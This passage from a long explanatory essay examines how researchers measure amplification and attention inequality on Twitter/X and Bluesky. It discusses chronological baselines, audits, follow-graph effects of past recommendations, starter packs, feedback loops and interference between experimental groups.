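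Another possible explanation is that politicians who post a lot and have a wide reach strongly affect their party's total but count only once in a comparison of individuals. To guard against this, the team repeatedly redrew each party's members at random and repeated the analysis without top government officials. The results were similar. In Canada, however, the government was Liberal, so the second check left all the prominent Conservatives in. The individual figures also varied so much within parties that a moderate association could have gone undetected.

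The party total is better for estimating how likely a citizen is to see anything from a party, while the individual figures are more useful to a politician who suspects that the ranking disadvantages them.

Neither figure measures how concentrated attention was across Twitter. To find out whether ranking concentrated attention, researchers would have to cut the treatment group to the size of the control group, since low counts raise a Gini index by chance, and then calculate an inequality index over all authors for each group. Twitter had the data to do this. Its researchers published indices for a very large population of authors in 2022, as described earlier, but without a chronological group for comparison.

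### Two timelines for the same person

Milli and colleagues came closer to measuring concentration, on a much smaller scale. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users through a site for paid online tasks. A browser extension collected the first ten Tweets from each person's ranked timeline while hiding them from view. At the same moment, the researchers got the chronological timeline by requesting the newest Tweets from Twitter's servers. Many people took part more than once, which produced 1,730 pairs of timelines. On average, only 2.35 of the ten Tweets appeared in both.

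| | Chronological | Ranked |
|---|---|---|
| Median likes per Tweet | 39 | 744 |
| Average links per Tweet | 0.40 | 0.11 |
| Median followers of the author | 139,874 | 92,959 |
| Average followers of the author | 3.9 million | 4.9 million |
| Verified authors | 50% | 39% |
| Authors the reader follows | 69% | 57% |

The typical author in the ranked timelines had fewer followers than the typical author in the chronological ones, but the average following was larger. A few very large accounts can raise the average, and the most prominent was Elon Musk's, which had 151 places in the chronological timelines and 1,387 in the ranked ones, about nine times as many. Ron Filipkowski had the next largest gain, with 144 more places. The accounts that lost the most places were mostly news outlets. Reuters fell from 532 places to 14, the *New York Times* from 529 to 135 and CNN from 365 to 119.

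These counts allow a rough comparison of concentration, with ten places in each of the 1,730 timelines of each kind:

| Share of all places | Chronological | Ranked |
|---|---|---|
| Leading account | 3% (Reuters) | 8% (Musk) |
| Top 10 accounts | 20% | 17% |
| Top 25 accounts | 33% | 25% |
| Top 25 accounts, without Musk | 32% | 17% |

Ranking therefore increased the leading account's share but greatly reduced the share of the group behind it. By the top-25 measure, the chronological feed was clearly more concentrated than the ranked one. These shares cover only the top of the distribution, so they don't measure how ranking affected the many authors who appeared once or never.

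This doesn't contradict the centralization index of Efstratiou and colleagues, who used the same data. Their index rose under ranking mainly because of Musk. They also counted how many participants saw an account, not how many times it appeared, so an account gains nothing in their index by filling several places in one person's feed, as frequent posters do under chronological order.

Milli and colleagues think news outlets probably lost places because they post more often than ordinary accounts. Links may be another reason. Efstratiou and colleagues studied 2,667 accounts that at least three participants followed. After controlling for other characteristics, they found that accounts that posted more links did worse in the ranked feed. Accounts that posted agitating content did better, and the number of followers made no clear difference. The best predictor of a gain was whether Musk had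 replied to or retweeted the account since buying Twitter. On average, this was associated with 1.5 more of the 376 participants seeing the account.

Musk's gain may be weak evidence about ranked feeds in general. During the study, the newsletter Platformer reported that Twitter had deployed code to boost Musk's Tweets, which Musk denied. Twitter could have removed such a rule without changing the rest of the ranking, and this would probably have lowered the top 25 accounts' share even further.

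The participants also said whether they wanted to see Tweets like each of those in the two timelines. They liked the ranked selection slightly more overall (by 0.06 standard deviations) but its political Tweets less (by 0.18), so neither timeline was clearly what they wanted. The participants were younger than Twitter users in general and leaned more toward the Democrats, so the lists of winners and losers might look different for another group. For instance, Musk's was the account that most of them followed.

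### Audits with automated accounts

Other researchers have used sock puppets, which are accounts that a program controls. Two audits from 2021 seem to disagree about whether ranking spreads attention. In *More Accounts, Fewer Links*, Jack Bandy and Nicholas Diakopoulos used eight puppets that imitated users from different communities, and found that ranked timelines showed more accounts and fewer links. According to Efstratiou and colleagues' summary, ranking also increased exposure to niche partisan accounts and reduced exposure to bipartisan sources. In *Auditing algorithmic bias on Twitter*, Bartley, Abeliuk and colleagues (2021) reported that ranking increased the inequality of exposure to tweets from "friends", the accounts that a user follows.

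The difference may come from what they counted. Suppose a puppet follows ten accounts and looks at 50 posts. In the chronological feed, each of the ten accounts has five posts. In the ranked feed, 20 posts come from 20 different strangers, and the other 30 come from accounts the puppet follows. Six of those accounts have 12, 8, 4, 3, 2 and 1 posts, and the other four have none.

| | Chronological | Ranked |
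|---|---|---|
| Different authors seen | 10 | 26 |
| Gini index among the ten friends | 0 | 0.65 |

In the example, ranking more than doubles the number of authors, as in the first audit, and makes exposure among friends far less equal, as in the second. The two results are therefore compatible, but the example can't prove that they arose this way, because it assumes that friends post equally often. If one friend had filled most of the chronological feed, a ranked feed that limited repeats could have shown more authors and also treated friends more equally. The audits would then conflict, and the difference would have to come from whom the puppets followed or from changes to Twitter's algorithm. Researchers would need to calculate both measures on the same timelines to determine whether the results conflict.

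Neither measure shows how concentrated attention is across a platform. If 1,000 readers each saw 10 authors in a chronological feed and 26 in a ranked one, the ranked feed would be more varied for each reader. But if everyone saw the same 26 authors, those 26 would get all the attention. Counting authors separately for each reader can't reveal this, so auditors have to pool the feeds of many readers, using accounts that resemble the platform's real users.

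Chronological feeds also change by the hour, so the baseline depends on when auditors collect them. *The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew* (2025) used the first 50 Tweets of each feed, collected twice a day in November 2022, between about 6 and 9 a.m. and between 6 and 9 p.m. Pacific time. Authors who usually posted around noon in California were unlikely to appear in that baseline, and might look amplified if a ranked feed showed their posts later. The researchers randomized the exact times within each window, which helps only a little. Efstratiou and colleagues describe the main result as a small but consistent skew toward right-leaning authors in the ranked feed.

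### Recent comparisons on X

Most comparisons published in 2025 and 2026 describe older versions of the feed because the data take a long time to analyze. Morosini and colleagues published theirs in July 2026, but their 1,120 AI-controlled accounts had browsed X in November 2024. The experiment in which the For You feed shifted users' political opinions also compared it with a chronological feed.

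Morosini and colleagues measured how often each feed showed authors whose follower count was above the sample median. These authors wrote 64.5% of the posts in the Following feed, which was still chronological. On average, the For You feed showed them 3.4% more often, a difference well within the margin of error. But for right-leaning accounts, For You showed them 38% more often than Following did, and for left-leaning accounts, 11% less often.

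It would therefore be wrong to conclude that For You was neutral toward popular authors. The measure also treats an author just above the median the same as Musk, so attention could have moved from moderately popular authors to the most famous ones without affecting the result.

X's recommendations also influenced the Following feed in this audit, because each AI-controlled account had chosen whom to follow from the page where X suggests accounts. If X suggested mostly large accounts, both feeds would have favored them from the start, and comparing the feeds would not have revealed that shared bias.

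### The end of the chronological default

In November 2025, Musk announced that Grok, the AI model built into X, now also ranked posts in the Following feed. He said users could still get an unfiltered chronological version. Social Media Today reported that X had switched on the change automatically for everyone with the latest version of the app. The app also opened on For You even if a user had last used Following. Twitter had tried something similar in January 2023, but Fortune (2023) reported that it backed down after two weeks and let people return to whichever feed they had used last.

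The reports describe the same new default but differ on how users could avoid it. NDTV relayed instructions to switch back through a menu. The Tech Outlook's *X Tests New ‘Most Recent’ and ‘Popular Posts’ Filters for Following Tab* described a choice between two sort orders that one user had found on November 24, but the article's author couldn't find it on an iPhone. In February 2026, after many complaints from iPhone users, PiunikaWeb (2026) ran tests and found that everyone could still choose "Most recent" on the website, but only accounts with a paid Premium subscription had the choice in the mobile apps. Grok's replies to users had described a menu option that the outlet's reporter couldn't find on an Android phone.

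A small outlet ran these tests on a few devices, and X may have changed the setting again since. The tests suggest that a chronological feed was still available in early 2026, but that many people on phones would have had to pay for it or switch to the website. A workaround from Grok was to put all the accounts one follows into a list and read that instead.

Before November 2025, auditors could get a chronological baseline by opening the Following tab. Anyone who does the same now may be comparing two ranked feeds. Suppose an author has 5% of the places in a truly chronological feed, 8% in the ranked Following feed and 10% in For You. The correct amplification ratio is 2, but an auditor who mistook the ranked Following feed for a chronological one would report 1.25. The same mistake could also overstate amplification if the two rankings favored different authors.

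An auditor can confirm that a feed is chronological by checking that each post or repost is older than the one above it. Recruiting real users is harder. If only subscribers can choose the chronological order on their phones, people who use it there are unlikely to be typical, and comparing them with everyone else would partly measure the difference between subscribers and non-subscribers.

The audits of 2022 to 2024 couldn't separate the effect of ranking from that of adding out-of-network posts. With the ranked Following feed, an auditor can now compare three feeds: chronological Following, ranked Following and For You. In the example, ranking posts from the accounts that readers follow multiplies the author's share by 1.6 (from 5% to 8%), and moving to For You multiplies it by another 1.25 (from 8% to 10%). The first step tests ranking more cleanly than the earlier audits could, because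 it compares the same accounts in two orders. The second step isolates the effect of out-of-network posts only if X ranks both feeds in the same way, which an outsider can't assume.

Some evidence suggests that a language model would favor authors who are already popular. Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences*, had three commercial models repeatedly pick ten posts out of 100. The posts came from 1,000 survey respondents who used Twitter. Even when the models saw only the text, the authors they picked had an average of about 57,000 followers, compared with 6,300 for those they passed over. When the models could also see likes and reposts, the average for the authors they picked rose to about 116,000.

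Much of that gap may come from a few very large accounts, because follower count explained less than 1% of the variation in what the models picked from text alone. Pagan and colleagues didn't test Grok or X's own system. A chronological feed also favors popular authors, since their posts appear in each additional follower's feed. The result would matter for X if Grok also moved popular authors' posts up within each of those feeds.

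X keeps changing the ranked feed too. Hutchinson (2026) reported in *X boosts the posts of users' mutuals* that X updated its code in July 2026 to prioritize posts from people who follow each other. This should help somebody like the baker, who may follow many customers back, more than a celebrity who follows almost nobody. Audits from June and August could therefore report different amplification for the same author, even if both used a truly chronological baseline and the author's posts and followers had stayed the same.

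## How past recommendations shape the follow graph

Account suggestions, search results and ranked feeds all influence whom people follow, so the chronological baseline already includes some of the recommender system's past effects. This is probably the most serious objection to the baseline, and Lum and Lazovich center their Knight First Amendment Institute essay on it.

### The argument and its premises

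The argument has three premises:

1. A reverse-chronological feed shows posts from the accounts a reader follows, so an author's reach in it depends on the follow graph.
2. People follow accounts they have come across, so the follow graph depends on past exposure.
3. The platform's ranking, account suggestions and search results determined that exposure.

If the platform favored some accounts in the past, the baseline already includes the followers they gained as a result. Dividing by the baseline then removes part of the effect the researcher wanted to find.

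The first premise is true almost by definition, but the other two are matters of degree. People also follow friends, employers and footballers they knew before they joined, and they find accounts through links on other websites. The objection doesn't apply to an author whose followers all came in these ways, but it may apply to nearly the whole following of an author who was unknown until the platform promoted them. The argument therefore shows that the baseline can hide amplification, but not how much.

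The error can also go the other way. If a platform's search results ranked an author low for years, the author has fewer followers than they would otherwise have. A ranked feed that now treats this author like any other could appear to amplify them.

### A simulation with a biased past

Lum and Lazovich illustrate the argument with a simulation of 100 accounts. In each round, every account draws a number from the same bell curve and posts it. The number stands for the account's current interests, so a post is relevant to a reader if its number is close to the reader's own. The platform favors some of the accounts for no good reason, and sorts posts by

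score = distance between the two numbers − b × (1 for a favored author, 0 for any other)

The recommender shows each reader the posts with the lowest scores. If b is 1, a favored author's post at a distance of 1.2 scores 0.2 and ranks above an ordinary post at a distance of 0.3. Readers have a 5% chance of following each account they are shown.

After 50 rounds of this, Lum and Lazovich run the simulation for five more. They count how often the favored accounts appear in ranked timelines during those five rounds and divide by how often they appear in chronological ones. When b was the same in all 55 rounds, the ratio showed no amplification, however large b was. When the first 50 rounds were unbiased, the ratio reached about 4 for large values of b in the last five. When b was 1 for the first 50 rounds and then changed, the ratio was below 1 for small new values and barely above 1 even for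 very large ones.

In a hypothetical example of these results, the platform favors ten of the 100 accounts. A neutral system would give those ten 10% of the places.

| History | Favored accounts' share, chronological | Favored accounts' share, ranked | Measured ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No boost, then a boost | 10% | 40% | 4 |
| The same boost throughout | 40% | 40% | 1 |
| A boost, then a smaller one | 40% | 30% | 0.75 |

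In the last row, the favored accounts still get three times their neutral share, but an auditor would report that the ranking reduces their exposure by 25%. The report would be correct about the ranking, but it would be wrong to conclude that the platform treats these accounts unfairly.

The simulation is an extreme case because every account's interests change completely in each round, so following an account doesn't predict whether its next post will be relevant. The follow graph therefore records only past exposure, whereas on a real platform it also contains a lot of information about taste. Lum and Lazovich acknowledge that real people would choose the accounts they find most interesting. They kept the model this simple because the choice of neutral baseline would otherwise be controversial.

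### Current and inherited effects

The objection is easier to assess if we split amplification into two factors:

total effect = current effect × inherited effect

Each of the three is a ratio of an author's reach in two situations:

- The current effect is reach in the ranked feed divided by reach in a chronological feed, both with today's follow graph.
- The inherited effect is reach in a chronological feed with today's follow graph, divided by reach in a chronological feed with the graph that would have formed under a neutral system.
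- The total effect is reach in the ranked feed with today's graph, divided by reach in a chronological feed with the neutral graph.

The total effect equals the current effect times the inherited effect, because reach in a chronological feed with today's graph is the denominator of the first and the numerator of the second. Suppose an author reaches 3,000 people in the ranked feed and would reach 2,500 in a chronological one. With a neutral history, the author would have had fewer followers and reached only 1,000 in a chronological feed. The current effect is 3,000/2,500, or 1.2, the inherited effect is 2,500/1,000, or 2.5, and the total effect is 1.2 × 2.5 = 3.0. Comparing only today's two feeds would show amplification of 20%, although the author reaches three times as many people as they would have without the platform's help.

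Excess inequality splits in the same way, except that the parts are added instead of multiplied. The footballer in the earlier example had 90 followers and nine other authors had 10 each, which gave a Gini index of 0.40 in the chronological feed and 0.25 in the ranked one. If all ten authors would have had 18 followers each under a neutral system, the neutral index is 0. The current part is then −0.15, the inherited part +0.40 and the total +0.25. The ranking spreads attention more evenly than the chronological feed, even though the platform as a whole has concentrated it.

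Defenders of the chronological baseline can reply that the current effect is still well defined and is what a change of ranking would alter. If the platform switched to a chronological feed tomorrow, the author's reach would fall from 3,000 to 2,500, not to 1,000, because the author would keep their followers. Lum and Lazovich seem to accept this much, since they write that the comparison captures the "marginal amplification due to the ranking model alone". The reply is good enough for an engineer choosing between two rankings, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to know whether the platform made an author famous.

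Even the current effect depends on the follow graph as well as the ranking. In the simulation, the same boost had a current effect of about 4 on a neutral follow graph and about 1 on a graph that the boost had helped to build. A ratio close to 1 may therefore mean that the ranking is harmless, or that it has favored the same accounts for so long that the follow graph already reflects their advantage.

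The inherited effect is much harder to measure, because nobody has observed the neutral graph. Researchers would also have to decide whether a neutral system lacks only the ranked feed or also account suggestions and search, and each choice would give a different inherited effect. The experiment by Huszár and colleagues measured something in between, because many people in its control group had spent four years choosing whom to follow without a ranked home timeline.

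### Seven weeks with and without the algorithm

An experiment can also create an inherited effect and measure it. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) did this in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, the study mentioned earlier in which the For You feed shifted users' opinions. In July 2023 they recruited active American users of X through the survey company YouGov. They randomly assigned each person to the For You feed or the Following feed, which was still chronological, and paid people to stay on their assigned feed for about seven weeks. The final survey was completed by 4,965 participants.

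Before the experiment, 76% of the participants had used For You and 24% the chronological feed. The researchers compared people only with others who had started on the same feed. This gave them two experiments, one turning the algorithm on and one turning it off. At the end, they collected the lists of accounts that 2,387 participants followed.

| Feed before | Feed during the experiment | Followed any conservative account | Followed any political activist |
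|---|---|---|---|
| Chronological | Chronological | 8.0% | 12.0% |
| Chronological | For You | 11.7% | 14.4% |
| For You | For You | 9.8% | 12.5% |
| For You | Chronological | 10.0% | 11.8% |

Turning the algorithm on made people more likely to follow conservative accounts (p = 0.025). The result for political activists overall is less certain (p = 0.061), but a more detailed analysis found a clear increase for conservative activists and none for liberal ones. Turning the algorithm off had no significant effect on whom people followed. Gauthier and colleagues conclude that users kept following the accounts they had found through the algorithm. They inferred this by comparing groups, because they collected each user's list of followed accounts only once and couldn't see whether individual users kept or dropped accounts. The inference is plausible because switching feeds doesn't remove any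 follows.

These follows changed the chronological baseline. A browser extension recorded the first 100 posts in each participant's chronological and For You feeds, regardless of which one they had been using. Among people who had started on the chronological feed, those who then spent seven weeks on For You had 60% more posts by conservative accounts in their chronological feeds than those who had stayed chronological. The shares were about 24% and about 15%, a difference of 9.0 percentage points. Before the experiment, the two groups' chronological feeds hadn't differed in this way.

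The inherited effect for conservative accounts was about 1.6 after only seven weeks. The confidence interval runs from 2.6 to 15.5 percentage points, or roughly 1.2 to 2.0 as a ratio. Across all participants, For You showed conservative posts about 20% more often than the chronological feed did at the same moment, a current effect of 1.2. Multiplying the two gives a total effect of about 1.9 for newly exposed users. This figure is rough because the two factors come from different groups, and one counts conservative posts while the other counts posts by conservative accounts. Still, an auditor who compared these users' two feeds in September 2023 would probably have missed most of the effect.

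The estimate of 1.6 needs some caution. Only 599 people ran the extension at the end, and if the usual quarter of them had started on the chronological feed, the estimate comes from about 150 people. It is also surprisingly large next to the increase of 3.7 percentage points in the table. Chronological order may explain this, since one newly followed account that posts all day can fill much of a feed. People who had chosen the chronological feed may also react to an algorithm differently from those who hadn't.

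The experiment supports the second and third premises, at least for political accounts on X in 2023, but it doesn't show whether the follow graph became more concentrated.

### Account suggestions and popular authors

Twitter's account suggestions provide better evidence on concentration. Twitter introduced its "Who to Follow" panel on July 30, 2010, and rolled it out to everyone in about a week. *WTF*, Twitter's own description of the service by Gupta, Goel and colleagues, reports that it went on to create millions of connections a day.

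*The Effect of Recommendations on Network Structure* (Su, Sharma and Goel, 2016) compared the four weeks before and after Twitter rolled out its recommendation panel. New follows rose from an average of 7.7 million a day to 9.5 million. Accounts with up to 10,000 followers gained new followers roughly 15% faster, while those with 100,000 or more gained them about 50% faster. Twitter released no other major product at the time, so the panel very likely caused the increase.

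Su and colleagues attribute the advantage of popular accounts to the way the panel chose its suggestions, which were mostly friends of friends. In a simplified version of the algorithm, the system picks at random one of the accounts you follow, then one of the accounts that account follows. The second step amounts to picking a follow at random and suggesting the account it points to. An account with 10,000 followers has 100 times as many follows pointing to it as an account with 100, so the system suggests it about 100 times as often. Su and colleagues prove this for networks in which each account has a set number of follows and followers, but who follows whom is otherwise random.

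Without suggestions, popular accounts gain more followers than small ones, but less than proportionally more. For example, an account with 100 followers might gain 10 a month, and one with 10,000 might gain 300. If suggestions add followers in proportion to popularity, bringing the small account 1.5 more and the large one 150 more, the small account grows 15% faster and the large one 50% faster. These invented numbers reproduce the pattern on Twitter, but the real gap also arose because people were much more likely to accept a suggestion if the account was popular.

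Large accounts end up further ahead here than they would have without the panel, which is the right comparison for an inherited effect. The gap need not widen over time, however. In the example, the small account still grows by a larger percentage than the large one, so it catches up, but more slowly than it would have without the suggestions.

A natural experiment of a few weeks can't show what years of suggestions do, so researchers have used simulations. *Exposure Inequality in People Recommender Systems* (Fabbri, Croci and colleagues, 2021) started with 500,000 users of Tuenti, a Spanish social network, and the 2.8 million links between them. In each of 20 rounds, a random fifth of the users received three suggestions from among their friends of friends and accepted one on average. This added about 2 million links.

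They tested four ways of choosing the suggestions:

- collaborative filtering, which finds patterns in who follows whom;
- SALSA, a random-walk method on which Twitter based its panel;
- Adamic-Adar, which gives less weight to connections through accounts with many links;
- a random choice among friends of friends.

The Gini index of follower counts kept rising under all four methods, but much faster under collaborative filtering and SALSA. Even random choice raised it, presumably because popular accounts are friends of friends to more people. In one of the networks, the most popular 1% of a minority group received more than 75% of that group's suggestions after only five rounds. The model has no unfollowing, and users can only follow accounts that the system suggests, so it probably exaggerates how quickly suggestions reshape a real network.

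*Delayed and Indirect Impacts of Link Recommendations* (2023) simulates recommendations in a network that also grows naturally. In the simulations, friend-of-friend suggestions could reduce inequality in the number of connections at first but make it substantially higher in the long term. The effects could also persist after the suggestions stopped, in part because the added links had changed how the network grew by itself. A platform that tested its suggestions for only a month could therefore get even the direction of the long-term effect wrong.

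### One ranking rule on two sets of posts

Inherited followers can also change a ranking's effect today. Morini, Pansanella and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Effects of Recommender Systems and Network Structure*, simulated 1,000 users over 30 days on a network where a few users had far more connections than the rest. All users behaved identically and reacted at random to posts in their feeds. The table gives the Gini index of how often each creator appeared in feeds.

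| Order of posts | Posts from everyone | Up to 60% of places for followed accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Newest first | 0.32 | 0.37 |
| Most popular first | 0.85 | 0.73 |

Popularity ranking greatly increased inequality in both columns, but it favored different creators in each. When it ranked everyone's posts together, the winners were more or less random and had no more connections than other creators. When it gave priority to followed accounts, the best-connected creators gained most, and the share of users reached by the top 5% by connections was up to 40 percentage points higher than under the chronological version. Creators with few or a moderate number of connections generally lost reach.

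If past recommendations had created the follow connections, the ranking would be amplifying an advantage that those recommendations produced. Morini and colleagues warn that observed inequalities "should not be read as effects of the recommender alone", and their results support this. The follow graph stays fixed throughout the simulation, so creators who get more exposure never gain followers from it. If they did, the best-connected creators would presumably pull even further ahead. The figures also depend on the size of the network. As it grew, up to 10,000 users, the feed that prioritized followed accounts behaved more and more like the one that ranked everyone's posts together.

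### Whether Bluesky escapes the problem

A platform that had never ranked its feed would seem to have a follow graph less shaped by past recommendations. Bluesky comes fairly close, since its default Following feed is reverse-chronological and users have to choose any other feed themselves. In *Out-of-Network Attention Dynamics on Bluesky*, Failla, Mesina and Rossetti (2026) therefore treat Bluesky's follow graph as a structural baseline and ask how far people's attention goes beyond it.

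They analyzed 173 million likes, reposts, replies and quotes by 1.1 million users between February and September 2023.

| Whose post the user engaged with | Share of interactions |
|---|---|
| An account the user followed | 62.3% |
| Another account, after a followed account had reposted or quoted the post | 12.2% |
| An account two follow hops away | 18.3% |
| An account further away | 7.2% |

An author is two hops away if the user follows somebody who follows the author. The first and third rows add up to 80.6% of interactions within two hops. To find out whether this is more than popularity alone would produce, Failla and colleagues compared it with a Chung–Lu model, a random network in which each account keeps its expected number of followers and of accounts followed:

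probability that u follows a = (accounts u follows × followers of a) / all follows in the network

If a reader follows 100 accounts and an author has 500 followers, in a network with a million follows, the probability that the reader follows the author is 100 × 500 / 1,000,000, or 5%. If each of the 100 accounts the reader follows in turn follows ten others, those 1,000 follows each have a 500 in a million chance of pointing to the author, so the expected number of two-hop paths between reader and author is 0.5. Under this model, only 22.4% of the interactions would have been within two hops.

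The gap of 58 percentage points shows that attention on Bluesky stays close to the follow graph. Some of this must be due to the default feed, which mostly shows people posts from accounts they follow. More importantly, the random network changes who follows whom but keeps every account's expected number of followers. If past exposure had given an author ten times as many followers as a neutral system would have, the author would still have about that many in the random network. The model is useful for studying how local attention is, but it can't remove an advantage that authors gained from past exposure.

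Failla and colleagues also measured how often contact with an unfamiliar author led to a follow. They looked at 22 million pairs in which a user had engaged with an author they didn't follow, without a repost or quote by a followed account. Within 30 days, the user followed the author in 11.9% of pairs that began two hops apart and 3.3% of those further apart. New follows therefore tend to form near existing ones even where the default feed has no ranking model. Authors who are well connected early may keep their lead without a recommender system, so the follow graph would probably be very unequal even if past recommendations had been neutral.

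Bluesky's follow graph has become harder to use as a baseline since 2023. In June 2024, Bluesky introduced starter packs, lists of up to 150 accounts that a user can follow with one click. *Bootstrapping Social Networks* (Balduf, Sokoto and colleagues, 2025) found that by the end of that year starter packs had created about 309 million follows, a fifth of all follows on the platform, and 94% of these were still in place. The packs accounted for up to 43% of a day's new follows.

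The benefits were uneven. Only 6.25% of users belonged to a pack, and over four weeks they gained up to 85% more new followers than similar users who weren't in one. Accounts that ended up in many packs were already more popular before the feature existed, and the gap between them and other members widened over time. Balduf and colleagues see evidence of a rich-get-richer effect.

*Who Belongs Together?* (2026) classifies starter packs as non-algorithmic recommendation because users put them together by hand. Their effect therefore counts as inherited amplification if "neutral" means free of recommendations through any platform feature, but not if it only means free of algorithms. Starter packs also helped many users who came from X (formerly Twitter) rebuild their old communities. An author who became famous with the help of Twitter's suggestions could bring that fame, and with it Twitter's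 bias, to Bluesky. Bluesky in 2023 avoids feedback from a default ranked feed, but its follow graph doesn't have a neutral history.

Researchers can estimate part of the inherited effect by removing follows that came from starter packs. Balduf and colleagues identified these follows by looking for bursts that matched a pack's members. Removing them lowered the average account's follower count from 62 to 50. Researchers could do the same for individual authors. If 400 of an author's 1,000 followers came through packs, removing them leaves 600, and the inherited effect is 1,000/600, or about 1.7. But if half of those 400 would have followed the author anyway, the neutral number is 800 and the effect is only 1.25. The estimate can also be too low, because some of the remaining 600 may have discovered the author through people who had used a pack. Su and colleagues had the same difficulty with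 clicks on Twitter's "Follow" button, which is why they compared total follows before and after the launch.

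## Separating the algorithm's effect from users' responses

Recommendations influence whom people follow and what they like, reply to and post. These actions influence later recommendations, so any attempt to separate the algorithm's contribution to attention inequality from its users' contribution must account for this feedback.

### How the loop works

The ranking determines which posts users see, which affects what they like, reply to and repost. These responses affect what authors post next, and the platform then uses both the responses and the new posts to retrain the ranking. Efstratiou and colleagues note that former Twitter employees are among those who think this feedback loop makes algorithmic effects hard to measure.

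The loop can mislead a platform about what people like. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated users who choose the item with the highest value of

position^(−0.8) × the user's own preference for the item

Suppose a user has a preference of 0.2 for the item in first place and 0.6 for the item in tenth place. The first item scores 0.2 and the tenth scores 0.095, because tenth place multiplies the preference by 0.16. The user picks the item they like less, and the next round of training uses that choice as evidence of their taste.

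Chaney and colleagues ran the simulation with 100 users and ten new items per round. When they trained each recommender system only once, users' choices temporarily became slightly more similar than they would be under ideal recommendations, then returned to that level. When they retrained the systems every round, all of them except random recommendation made users' choices more and more similar, without a corresponding benefit to the users. Repeated retraining also magnified the systems' effects on how unequally users chose items. Matrix factorization, which infers tastes from patterns in past choices, made users' choices about as similar as content filtering did, which matches users to items by the items' attributes, but it produced more inequality, as measured by the Gini index.

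Nobody's taste changes in this simulation and nobody imitates anyone, so the excess similarity comes entirely from systems learning from choices they had influenced. The simulation is too small to produce a celebrity, since each user chooses an item at most once and no item can be chosen more than 100 times. But it shows why researchers can't tell from a platform's logs, however large, what its audience would have done without recommendations. Tests on such logs also favor new systems similar to the one running when users made their choices. Chaney and colleagues suggest that platforms at least record what they recommended alongside what users did.

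### Replies and disagreement on X

The loop may work in different directions depending on the type of engagement. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) describes a common hypothesis that people engage with posts that match their politics and then see more of them. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) proposes nearly the opposite for replies. People often reply to posts they disagree with, and X may then show them more such posts.

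In September and October 2024, researchers collected the feeds of 715 American X users through a browser extension. A language model labeled the posts for 19 basic values, such as caring, tradition and security, and the participants stated their own values. To measure amplification, the researchers looked only at posts from accounts each participant followed, and asked which of these the For You feed favored. This separates the effect of ranking from the effect of adding posts from accounts they didn't follow.

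The table gives the average rank correlation between people's own values and the values in several sets of posts. A correlation of 1 means perfect agreement.

| Posts | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Amplified by the For You feed | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Liked by the participants | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Reposted by the participants | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Replied to by the participants | −0.07 | 0.06 |

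The posts available from followed accounts had a correlation of 0.30, with no difference between the parties. People therefore followed accounts that broadly shared their values, but the ranking favored posts that matched those values less well.

Epstein and colleagues think replies may explain this, because X's 2023 code weighted a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like. (The ratio was ten in the August 2026 weights.) A Democrat who argues with a conservative post may then be shown more conservative posts.

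The evidence for this mechanism is thin. The engagement data include only 961 labeled events from 149 people, and replies made up 6.8% of engagement, which would be about 65 replies. The partisan gap also has a simpler explanation. The feed amplified tradition, security and conformity most. If it did this equally for everyone, it would suit Democrats less well even if it learned nothing from their replies. A replication again found a gap between the parties, but the correlation for Republicans was slightly positive. Epstein and colleagues say the mechanism still needs a causal test.

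Bonk (2026), in *Study Finds X Algorithm Prioritizes Ragebait That Disproportionately Impacts Democrats*, claimed more than the study showed. The study measured whether posts matched people's values, and a post about tradition can conflict with a reader's values without being hostile. The study also doesn't show whether the feed gave more attention to a few authors.

### Interference between groups

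An experiment can break the feedback loop between the algorithm and users' responses at one point by randomly assigning people to different feeds. But people in different groups still share a platform, so one group's treatment can affect the other group's outcomes, which is called interference.

Suppose an author would get 100 impressions per 1,000 users if everyone had a chronological feed, and 200 if everyone had a ranked one. The correct amplification ratio is 2. In an experiment, a control group of 1% of users gets the chronological feed and 99% get the ranked one. Almost all the accounts the control group follows belong to people with ranked feeds, who see this author more and repost more of the author's posts. Those reposts appear in the control group's feeds and raise the author's impressions there from 100 to 130. The experiment then gives a ratio of 200/130, or about 1.5.

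When ranking reduces an author's reach, the error also pulls the ratio toward 1, because people with ranked feeds see and repost fewer of that author's posts. Twitter's experiment with its 1% control group therefore probably understated both the increases and the decreases in reach that ranking caused.

The experiment can overstate amplification when a ranked feed gives an author more impressions but fewer reposts. The control group then sees fewer reposts of that author's posts than it would on a fully chronological platform, so the baseline is too low.

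Assigning whole communities to the same feed would reduce interference, because most people would follow accounts assigned to the same feed as their own. But it would also leave researchers with far fewer independent units to compare, which would make the results less precise.

### Short-run effects and creators' adaptation

In the short run, a new ranking changes which existing posts people see. Over months or years, it can also change whom they follow, what authors write and what the ranking model learns. A long experiment captures more of these effects, but the platform may replace the algorithm before the experiment ends. *The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew* cites such changes as a reason results from different years are hard to compare.

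Changes in what users post are especially hard to detect. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that people who post learn "what travels" from which messages ranking rewards, and that this gradually changes the supply of posts for everyone. If so, an experiment that finds little effect on readers' beliefs after three months doesn't rule out a large effect on the platform over several years.

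This is an argument in a commentary, not a measurement, but there is some evidence that authors adapt. *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, Narayanan's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, gives the example of U.S. politicians who learned to be less civil because uncivil posts got more attention. This example doesn't show how much the ranking contributed, since uncivil posts can also spread through reposts in a chronological feed.

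Randomizing readers can't reveal this adaptation, because both groups read posts by the same authors. In the earlier example, a news agency writes 96 of the day's 174 posts, so it has 55% of the places in the reader's chronological feed. Suppose the platform introduces a ranking that penalizes repeated authors and leaves the agency with 10% of places. Because extra posts no longer help, the agency cuts its output to 48 a day. Its share in the control group's chronological feeds falls to 48/126, or 38%. The experiment gives a ratio of 10/38, or 0.26, whereas the ratio to the feed before the change is 10/55, or 0.18.

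### Why the split is not unique

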